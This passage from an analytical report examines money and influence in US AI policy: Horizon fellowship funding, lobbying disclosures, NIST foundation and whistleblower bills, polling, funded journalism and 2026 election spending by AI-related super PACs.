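The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from the foundation Good Ventures. Both amounts are about right, but Horizon itself probably never received the $2.9 million, and the newspaper gave the wrong year for the $11.8 million.

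In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for that year's 15 fellows, or about $191,000 per fellow. The programme was then called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. The money went to the fellows, some of their hosts and the programme's running costs. Zwetsloot had no charity to receive the money at first, so Open Philanthropy incubated the project while he ran it.

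Horizon's tax return shows when the larger gift arrived, thanks to the same 2% test of public support that applies to the Center for Responsible Innovation. According to Siviq, Horizon took in $11,937,990 in 2022 and excluded $11,599,230 as the part of large gifts above 2% of its total support. Only one donor can have exceeded the 2% limit, because with two or more the gifts would add up to more than Horizon's whole revenue. That donor therefore gave:

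$$11{,}599{,}230 + 0.02 \times 11{,}937{,}990 \approx 11{,}837{,}990$$

Grantable lists a gift of exactly this sum, $11,837,990, from Good Ventures to Horizon and dates it to 2023. But Horizon's 2023 revenue was only $4.4 million, so the gift cannot have been part of it. Good Ventures therefore supplied about 99% of Horizon's first-year revenue. The remaining $100,000 matches a gift that Grantable attributes to the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. If it is the same gift, all of Horizon's first-year revenue came from the same network.

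Horizon now has more donors. It raised $29.4 million from 2022 to 2024, and the Good Ventures gift was about 40% of that. Two family funds, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, have also donated. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no money from companies or governments.

The independence of the newer money is hard to judge. Grantable lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, together more than Good Ventures gave. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which wealthy people recommend gifts that the manager makes in its own name. The donors could be new, the original ones or employees of AI companies. Horizon could settle this by publishing their names, with their permission.

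### The argument in 2023

Horizon's fellows became a public issue in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were leading the Senate's work on AI with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. According to Lazzaro, each of the three had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

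Critics objected that outside funders were paying people to help write the rules. They also said the fellows belonged to a network preoccupied with long-term risks, which could distract Congress from rules that would constrain technology companies immediately.

The network had ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Zwetsloot had worked there for a few months as a contractor. In 2022 Horizon's board consisted of its two founders and Helen Toner, who was then also a director of OpenAI. Zwetsloot responded to worries about former employees of AI companies by saying that some of them are quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there.

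The second complaint fits the facts less well. Blumenthal had recently proposed licensing AI, which would be a form of regulation, not a distraction from it. A critic could object separately that licences protect incumbents. Some fellows also worked on present harms. One of the 2022 group went to the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, and Zwetsloot mentioned another project on auditing AI tools for equity.

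Open Philanthropy's grant record names every fellow in the first group and the office where each one worked, so Lazzaro's description of the operation as covert is too strong. But a voter would have had to know where to look. Paying a fellow's salary is not a lobbying contact, so it would not have appeared in a lobbying report, and Horizon reported no lobbying on its 2022 tax return.

### The argument in 2025

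By the time the dispute returned in 2025, more of Horizon's congressional fellows had worked for Republicans than for Democrats. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, focused its coverage on effective altruism and limits to chip sales. It pointed to two profiles that Horizon had published. One fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other had worked at the Commerce Department bureau that runs those controls, studying whether they could reduce combined risks from AI and biotechnology. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a chip-sales bill called the GAIN AI Act that August, had also hosted a fellow.

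Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He described the arrangement as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress and called it "a conflict of interest."

The description is imprecise, because Horizon says it takes no corporate money and tighter export controls reduce chipmakers' sales. A more accurate version of his objection is that a foundation with Anthropic shares and strong views on AI paid for staff who worked on AI policy. That objection is legitimate even if no fellow ever acted on the conflict of interest.

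Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology, and that hosts decide what fellows work on. It also says it turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI and against heavy regulation, according to the Washington Examiner.

Horizon's best point is about hosts, since a senator can ignore a fellow's advice or end the placement, and a fellow who pushed a donor's agenda against the office's wishes would probably not last long. But a busy senator's staff rely on the fellow to tell them which problems are serious and which solutions would work, so a fellow can follow every instruction and still shape a decision. Horizon can hardly deny this influence, because it is the reason for having fellows.

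Its claim about screening is plausible today, but the original programme looked for people with an interest in, or knowledge of, the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology, which Open Philanthropy described as one of its top priorities. This was not a test of ideology, since someone could share that interest and oppose regulation, but it would still have drawn people who agreed with the funder that the subject was important. The current announcement asks more generally for expertise in emerging technology. Horizon also says it applies a conflict-of-interest policy when it chooses fellows, but this can't stop like-minded people from applying.

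Stretton's rule would be hard to apply because Good Ventures' network has views on nearly every part of AI policy, and a fellow who had to avoid those subjects would have almost nothing to do. Congress could solve the problem by paying for its own specialists, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are not a long-term solution by themselves and that government needs permanent in-house expertise. Until Congress does so, offices could at least publish each fellow's name, funder and subjects.

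### Whether a fellow has changed a bill

The best evidence of a fellow's influence on a bill would be two drafts, one from before the fellow worked on it and one with the fellow's edits. A signed account from the fellow's supervisor would be nearly as good, especially if it explained what the office had planned to do without the fellow. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders cannot demand the drafts. They can request records from agencies, but agencies may often withhold internal drafts.

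Neither side has produced evidence like this in the public dispute. The profiles show that two fellows worked on export controls, but they do not identify a sentence that either fellow wrote into a law or regulation. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act. While hosting the fellow, the office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about Nvidia's relationship with China. This timing is equally consistent with the fellow influencing the office and with the office already wanting to be tough on China and choosing a fellow who could help.

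That second explanation weakens any argument based on which offices hosted which fellows. Hosts interview and choose their fellows, so an office preparing a bill on chips has good reason to pick someone who understands chips. Counting the bills that came from offices with fellows would therefore exaggerate the fellows' effect.

Horizon's own records may allow a better comparison. Most fellows receive several offers and accept one, so some offices should have made an offer but ended up without a fellow. These offices are a fairer comparison group than Congress as a whole because they were interested in the same subjects. A researcher could compare the bills, amendments and letters from both sets of offices over the following two years. If only the offices that got a fellow moved towards the funder's positions, that would be good evidence of influence. With only 15 congressional placements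 by 2025, though, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

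## Research, briefings, lobbying and polls

Most groups have no fellow in the congressional offices they want to influence, so they have to persuade staff from outside, usually starting with a paper. In October 2026, for example, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would require AI companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

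### From a paper to a bill

Few legislators read think tank papers, so the authors brief congressional aides, in groups or one office at a time. A committee holding a hearing on the subject may invite an author to testify, which puts the paper's ideas on the public record. When an agency can act without Congress, a group can send it a written comment instead.

The idea then has to be written as a bill. Some groups draft a model bill, as the Center for AI Policy did, because an aide who covers many subjects has little time to write one. Other offices write their own text and ask groups to comment. A member of Congress has to introduce the bill, preferably with a cosponsor from the other party. Endorsements and coalition letters then help, mainly by reassuring other members that the bill has respectable supporters. These steps overlap, and some proposals skip several.

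Companies court the same aides and can spend more on them. In 2026 a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin on an industry-funded trip to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). Some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

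### The proposal for a NIST foundation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal agency that develops technical standards. In 2024 several of the new groups asked Congress to create a private foundation that could raise money for NIST's work, including on AI. The proposal is a useful example because most of its public steps are documented, though the private briefings are not.

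The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* argues for a foundation that could raise private money and spend it faster than a federal agency can. President Biden's 2023 executive order had given NIST new duties on AI, but the agency's budget was only about $1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, and it struggled to compete with companies for technical staff. Congress authorised a similar foundation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 1992, which has raised $2.2 billion since 1995.

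The Institute for Progress published its own paper in June 2024, suggesting that a foundation could pay for technical fellowships, quick tests of new AI systems, and large prizes for better ways to measure what AI can do. The institute argued that extra money from Congress would solve only some of NIST's problems, because federal hiring rules and slow budgeting would remain.

That same month, Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill to create the foundation. House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024) lists endorsements from many of the groups in earlier sections, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Policy and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Microsoft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and four former NIST directors also supported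 the bill. It imposes no new duties on AI companies, which makes such broad agreement easier to get.

The bill passed the House Science Committee within weeks (Brazille, 2024, *Effort to Create Fundraising Arm for NIST Advances in House*). Senator Chris Coons and three colleagues from both parties introduced *S. 4639* (2024) in the Senate on July 8. In Tech Policy Press' *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support Its Role in Shaping AI*, an employee of the Federation of American Scientists described the idea of a NIST foundation as "gaining traction" and cited a colleague's memo and the Institute for Progress's paper. That December, Breaking Defense's *To counter China and support national security, Congress must empower NIST* (2024) urged the outgoing Congress to pass the bill, which by then had more than 40 endorsers.

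Congress did not pass it. Stevens and Coons tried again in April 2025, and the Office of Senator Coons (2025) listed Google among the endorsers. By May 2026 the House version had not moved since its referral to committee on the day Stevens introduced it, according to Congress.wiki's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*.

The think tanks' papers probably did not prompt the bill. Stevens introduced it on June 7, so the committee's staff must have been drafting it before or while the Institute for Progress finished its June paper. The Federation of American Scientists' memo cites that paper, so it probably came later. NIST had written favourably about agency foundations in 2019, three years before the Institute for Progress existed. The bill would let the foundation pay for fellowships, as the Institute for Progress wanted, but older agency foundations already do that.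 The think tanks may well have advised the staff privately, and their papers gave supporters arguments to use, but the public record suggests that they helped advance the bill rather than originated it.

The proposal was also awkward because it came from groups with Open Philanthropy money and would allow Open Philanthropy to help pay for a federal agency's work. The Federation of American Scientists' memo named Open Philanthropy and Eric Schmidt among the donors with money for AI work. Open Philanthropy's Action Fund had given grants to both the federation and the Institute for Progress's advocacy arm, and Schmidt endorsed the bill.

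The memo rightly treated conflicts of interest as a serious concern, citing allegations that the National Football League had tried to influence which researchers received money it gave for a government study of brain disease. It recommended that a NIST foundation name its donors and give them no control over projects. The Center for AI Policy's endorsement left the foundation's board to set suitable boundaries. Putting them in the law would be safer, because a board that depends on donations has a reason to accommodate donors.

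### Attaching a proposal to a larger bill

A popular bill can still fail because Congress never finds time for it, so sponsors try to attach their proposals to legislation that has to pass. They recently tried this with protections for AI whistleblowers.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little protection because they mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would also protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security.

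MacKenzie's *Tech Policy, Civil Society Coalition Endorses AI Whistleblower Bill* announced a letter to Congress in which more than 20 groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public Knowledge and the National Whistleblower Center, endorsed the bill. It already had sponsors from both parties in both chambers, so the letter's purpose was to move it up a crowded agenda.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The whistleblower provisions in the June draft of the Great American AI Act also came from earlier bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

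The disadvantage of a large package is that negotiators can easily drop one part, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act appear to have done in July with the draft's whistleblower provisions.

### One lobbying report, line by line

Once a group talks to officials about bills often enough, it has to file lobbying reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) filed this one on October 17, 2024:

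| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period | July 1 to September 30, 2024 |
| Spending | $230,000 |
| Issue areas | Computer industry; science and technology; budget and appropriations |
| Lobbyists | Douglass Calidas and Satya Thallam |
| Contacted | House of Representatives and Senate |
| Affiliated organisations | None |

The group used the lobbying law's own definitions, so the $230,000 leaves out state lobbying, appeals to the public and most research.

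Under both the computer industry and science, the group entered the same general phrase about "responsible governance" of AI and other emerging technologies, which could cover almost any AI bill. Under the budget, it specifically listed the 2025 spending bills for the Commerce Department, which fund NIST. It did not name the NIST foundation bill, although it had endorsed the bill in June and Coons introduced the Senate version during this quarter. The general phrase may cover that bill, or the lobbyists may never have raised it.

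Other groups disclose more. In a January 2026 report, the Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026) listed bills by name and number, including the defense bill, the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation could easily do the same.

The lobbyists' earlier jobs are probably the most revealing part of the report. Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin. Thallam had been a senior counselor at the White House budget office and chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. Both would know which aide handles a subject and when a committee is still willing to change legislative text.

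The group left the line for affiliated organisations blank, although Open Philanthropy's Action Fund gave it a large grant that year. This line generally leaves out funders that do not help run the lobbying.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also hires outside lobbying firms. Legis1, a political news and data service, counted $2.81 million in lobbying spending from April 2024 to early 2026 and listed $980,000 in fees to three firms. Two lobbyists from a fourth firm, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones, have the kind of government experience that companies pay for. Neil Hill Global Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* shows that both had worked for Senator Maria Cantwell and for the Senate Commerce Committee, which received Coons's NIST bill in 2024. Jones had also been chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission. Legis1 was wrong to describe them as having no congressional experience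 and to conclude that the group was betting on technical expertise over connections.

### Nonprofit and company spending

Companies spend far more on lobbying than the nonprofits do. The table shows recent quarterly spending, using an average where the available total covers a longer period.

| Organisation | Lobbying per quarter | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | Third quarter of 2026 |
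| Google | $3.57 million | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | About $1.97 million | Second quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Nvidia | About $1.2 million | Average for 2025 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | About $400,000 | Average, April 2024 to December 2025 |

Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and the figures for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI come from *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's figure is the two labs' combined total of $3.17 million in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) minus OpenAI's spending. Nvidia's figure is a quarter of the $4.9 million reported for 2025 in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

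The average for Americans for Responsible Innovation assumes that Legis1's total covers seven quarters. The true figure is lower if Legis1 counted the outside firms' fees twice. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Even at $400,000 a quarter, Americans for Responsible Innovation would need a year to spend that much.

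The AI companies' lobbying spending is still rising. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, which leaves roughly $2.9 million for Nvidia after subtracting the other two companies' spending. But Stan reports that Anthropic spent about $1.97 million that quarter, more than Nvidia. The figures may conflict because POGO added outside firms' reports to the companies' own. Totals from different counts are therefore only roughly comparable.

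It is hard to tell whether some nonprofit spending is related to AI. Legis1 found two reports of $110,000 each from Open Philanthropy's Action Fund for the second quarter of 2026 and suggested they were connected to AI. The reports do not list a subject, and the fund also campaigns on housing and malnutrition.

The companies' totals, by contrast, overstate their AI lobbying because they cover much more than AI policy. Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's safety, privacy and energy, while OpenAI's worked on copyright and cloud computing. Almost all the lobbying Americans for Responsible Innovation reports concerns AI, so the gap on AI bills is smaller than the table shows, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

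The companies also disagree about regulation. Anthropic has funded Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". However, Henshall (2024) reported in TIME that companies which sounded cooperative in public tended to argue for voluntary or permissive rules in closed meetings.

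Lobbying by both AI companies and nonprofits has grown since 2023, but the companies have added far more money. OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in all of 2023 and $800,000 in the first half of 2024, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. The 2024 figure averages $400,000 a quarter, less than twice what Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that summer. By the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI was spending three times the nonprofit's recent average.

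AI lobbying has also become more crowded. Henshall counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023. An OpenSecrets analysis cited in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* puts the number at 774 in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that the share of federal lobbyists working at least partly on AI rose from 11% in 2022 to 26% in 2025. A nonprofit that could expect to be one of a few groups speaking to aides about AI in early 2023 now competes with more than 3,500 lobbyists for their time.

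### Polls

A group with less money than its opponents can still argue that voters agree with it. The AI Policy Institute, Daniel Colson's group, specialises in using polls to make that argument. YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the institute's first poll in July 2023. It found that 72% preferred to slow down the development of AI and 8% to speed it up, while 62% were concerned about AI, 21% excited and 16% neutral. Axios reported the results in August, the month the institute launched, so the poll also introduced the institute to Washington.

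Advocacy groups choose their own poll questions, and some are easy to agree with. In the same poll, 86% of respondents thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, but even someone who considers the chance tiny can honestly agree with that.

The question about feelings is easier to check, because the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign for AI laws, asked 11,201 adults a similar question less than two weeks later. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 36% were equally concerned and excited. The wording clearly mattered, since over a third of respondents chose Pew's middle option, but it did not create the pessimism. Concern outnumbered excitement by about three to one in the institute's poll and by about five to one in Pew's.

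A 2025 Gallup survey helps test the institute's finding that people prefer to slow AI down. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's group, which wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and had no obvious reason to want a cautious answer. In the survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% wanted the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The institute asked a slightly different question, and people may support safety rules without wanting a slowdown for its own sake. Still, these surveys suggest that the public caution in the institute's polls is real.

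Polls on particular bills deserve less trust. During the dispute over preemption, Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised a survey by the Institute for Family Studies in which Americans opposed adding preemption to the annual defense bill by three to one. Using a conservative think tank's poll was sensible when Republicans controlled the bill. But most people have no opinion on preemption until a pollster explains it, so their answers depend largely on the explanation. A trade group that asked whether companies should follow one national law or 50 different ones might well find a majority for preemption.

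Even a fairly worded poll question measures what people prefer but not how much they care, which legislators also want to know. Someone who wants AI to slow down may still vote entirely on grocery prices.

### Paid-for journalism

Donors also pay for reporting on AI, which reaches lawmakers as news. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, pays early-career reporters to cover AI and places them in newsrooms, which have included TIME and NBC News. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which also support policy advocacy. Critics object that donors with strong views on AI are paying for coverage of companies they want the government to regulate, and that readers will take it for ordinary journalism.

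Tarbell responds that donors have no say in the coverage and that the host newsroom's editors control the stories. That is a good answer to the charge that donors dictate articles, but like the Horizon Institute's similar argument about congressional offices, it doesn't address the influence that comes from funding and choosing the staff. An editor with a free AI reporter will probably run more stories about AI than the newsroom would have paid for, and Tarbell chooses which applicants get these positions. The extra coverage is not necessarily a problem, since local and specialist reporting is short of money and the AI companies have large publicity budgets. A note on each story naming Tarbell and its main donors would let readers judge for themselves.

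A single organisation can also do both journalism and advocacy. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the watchdog group whose Tim Stretton criticised Horizon's fellowships, has a news division that published the article on company lobbying. The division publishes policies on donations and editorial independence, but readers' ability to check its figures against the lobbying reports is a better safeguard.

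## Election spending by AI policy nonprofits and their opponents

Until the summer of 2025, AI policy groups mostly tried to persuade officials already in office. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched that August, aimed to elect people who would regulate AI lightly. Within months, advocates of stricter rules set up a rival network, Public First.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built a huge fund, backed friendly candidates in both parties and attacked candidates who wanted tighter rules. Leading the Future openly copied this method and shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile on a campaign finance site run by the writer Molly White.

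### How the two networks are built

Each network has an advocacy group, a lead super PAC and a separate arm for each party, so it can help Democrats under one name and Republicans under another. The spending figures below for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed, and those for Public First come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

| Part | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
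|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(4) | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future: raised $75.1 million | Public First: raised $4.9 million |
| Democratic arm | Think Big: spent $18.7 million | Jobs and Democracy: spent $18.5 million |
| Republican arm | American Mission: spent $16.3 million | Defending Our Values: spent $7.9 million |
| Other | Building the Future, for candidates who favour data centres: spent $2.5 million | None |

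Most of the money in the Leading the Future network starts in the lead super PAC, which had sent $20 million to each party arm by the end of June 2026. The lead super PAC's filings show that four people supplied about 99% of its money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned gift of another $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

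The network claims to have raised much more than this. In April it announced a total of more than $140 million, when its lead super PAC had disclosed about $75.5 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be in Build American AI, which can keep its donors private, and some may have been pledges. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center announced a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) alleging that two of the network's arms, Think Big and American Mission, had paid for goods and services through shell companies to hide how they spent their money.

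At Public First, by contrast, most of the money starts in the 501(c)(4). By the end of September, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to the Democratic arm and, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), about $7.9 million to the Republican one. These donations made up 80% of what the two arms had raised, and Public First Action does not have to name its own donors. The lead super PAC does disclose individual donations, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and about $2.2 million from other Anthropic employees.

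Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave the lead super PAC $500,000, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". The arrangement is standard, and Leading the Future also has a 501(c)(4). But unlike Public First, Leading the Future pays for its election advertising mainly through committees that disclose large individual donors.

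Two former congressmen founded Public First Action. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, leads its Republican arm, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, leads its Democratic one. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which refuses gifts from companies, whereas Public First Action has accepted $40 million from Anthropic. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's money reached Americans for Responsible Innovation, but an aide who meets the group's lobbyists may know that the lobbyists' boss also runs a super PAC, which could make the meeting feel different from one with an ordinary think tank.

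Americans for Responsible Innovation also has its own small political committee, ARI PAC. Unlike a super PAC, it may give directly to candidates, but no one may give it more than $5,000 a year. ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $162,500 in contributions received from January to early June and $107,000 given to candidates and other committees. The committee's recent donors included employees of Anthropic and of the evaluator METR. It gave $1,000 to Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican whom two other groups that favour regulation tried to defeat.

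### Whether Anthropic's $40 million is election money

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to Anthropic (2026), both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and the group may not use them to influence any candidate's election. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), described the first gift as money for candidates.

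Anthropic's account is consistent with the public figures. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), a source said that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by the end of June, so more than $60 million had come from other donors. By the end of September, Public First Action had transferred about $24.3 million to its three super PACs, which it could have done without using Anthropic's money.

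The restriction is still weaker than it looks, because a gift reserved for policy work frees other gifts for elections. Tax law adds to this effect. It bars a 501(c)(4) from making election work its primary activity, so the more Public First Action spends on policy, the more it can safely spend on elections. The line between policy work and election work is also unclear. FEC's *Public First Action Inc* lists the group as a filer of electioneering communications, which are broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election but need not tell anyone how to vote.

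People also disagree about whether to call this "industry" money or "safety" money. Citation Needed's profile mentions critics who think Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) denied this, saying that effective rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency requirements should spare smaller developers. Both labels are accurate, since "industry" describes the money's source and "safety" describes its purpose. Spending totals that use only one label can therefore mislead.

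Neither label fits the whole network very well, because Anthropic supplied at most about 40% of what Public First Action had raised by late July. The public doesn't know who gave most of the rest.

### Other spenders

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which Gage counts among the AI Populists, also oppose the industry. Guardrails Alliance is funded by AI workers, the American Federation of Teachers and a professors' association. Its super PAC and 501(c)(4) had together raised $11.7 million by October, according to Curi. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups mostly attack candidates they consider too close to the industry. Some Democrats objected when Guardrails Alliance targeted members of their party, warning that this could help elect Republicans less interested in regulation.

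Innovation Council Action was supposed to be a third large election spender. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched the 501(c)(4) in March 2026 with a claimed $100 million to promote President Trump's AI agenda. The White House disliked Leading the Future's support for Democrats, and the new group looked like a more loyal alternative. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* reported that a search of federal and state records almost three months later found no election spending. An officer had filed papers to dissolve the group in April and revoked them 11 minutes later. A video from the group on YouTube had 15 views. The group said that reports of its budget were still accurate, but the claimed $100 million should not be included in spending totals until some of it appears in a filing.

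The Alliance for a Better Future, which Gage labels pro-AI, is the hardest to classify. Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal that it launched in March as a pro-family coalition seeking laws to protect children from AI, with plans to spend at least eight figures. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group later paid for a Kansas advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate the technology for their own benefit. A conservative can consistently support child-safety rules and oppose Democratic ones, so labeling the group simply as for or against regulation will probably misdescribe it.

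### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of AI money in the 2026 elections range from less than $50 million to more than $200 million. Most are compatible because they measure different things.

| Total | Source and date | What it counts | Where Anthropic's side appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Gage, November 6 | Spending for or against candidates by AI-focused super PACs | With groups that want more regulation |
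| $48 million | Curi, October 14 | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors | Safety money |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center, September 29 | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and 501(c)(4)s | Industry money |

Gage's total consists of $27.9 million from groups that want lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. Curi's $48 million covers roughly the same groups as the $44.4 million. Curi's figure is three weeks older but larger, probably because it includes personal donations from people such as AI researchers.

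The figure of more than $180 million comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which counts money when a donor gives it, whether or not the recipient spends it on a candidate. Leading the Future's claim of $140 million and Anthropic's $40 million add up to $180 million, though the Campaign Legal Center may have reached its total another way. On June 12, Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) listed more than $237 million raised by 17 groups and $54 million spent, so a total based on gifts can be about four times as large as one based on spending.

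Classification matters almost as much. Public First's two arms had spent $26.4 million by December 1. Suppose a reader moves that sum from Gage's second group to her first, on the grounds that an AI company is one of the network's main donors:

$$\frac{27.9}{72.3}\approx 39\% \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \frac{27.9+26.4}{72.3}\approx 75\%$$

The industry's share of the same spending ranges from well under half to three-quarters, depending on how it is counted. The figures could therefore support a headline about AI companies buying an election or one about safety advocates outspending them.

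The $27.9 million figure is also probably too low. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Public First spent $26.4 million on the whole cycle, so Leading the Future must have spent at least $24.3 million on primaries alone. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election. Its total was therefore at least $34 million, much closer to Citation Needed's $37.6 million.

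Gage took her figure from Transformer's tracker. *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker automatically collects FEC data for a selected list of committees, so the total would be too low if a committee were missing from the list. Building the Future, which began advertising only in mid-October, may be missing, but it spent just $2.5 million and can't account for most of the gap. With Citation Needed's figure, groups that wanted more regulation still outspent Leading the Future, but by about $7 million rather than $16.5 million.

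### What happened in the 2026 races

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an obviously friendlier nominee.

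After that the networks became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table shows the November results that Gage lists for the two main networks, except for Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
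| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

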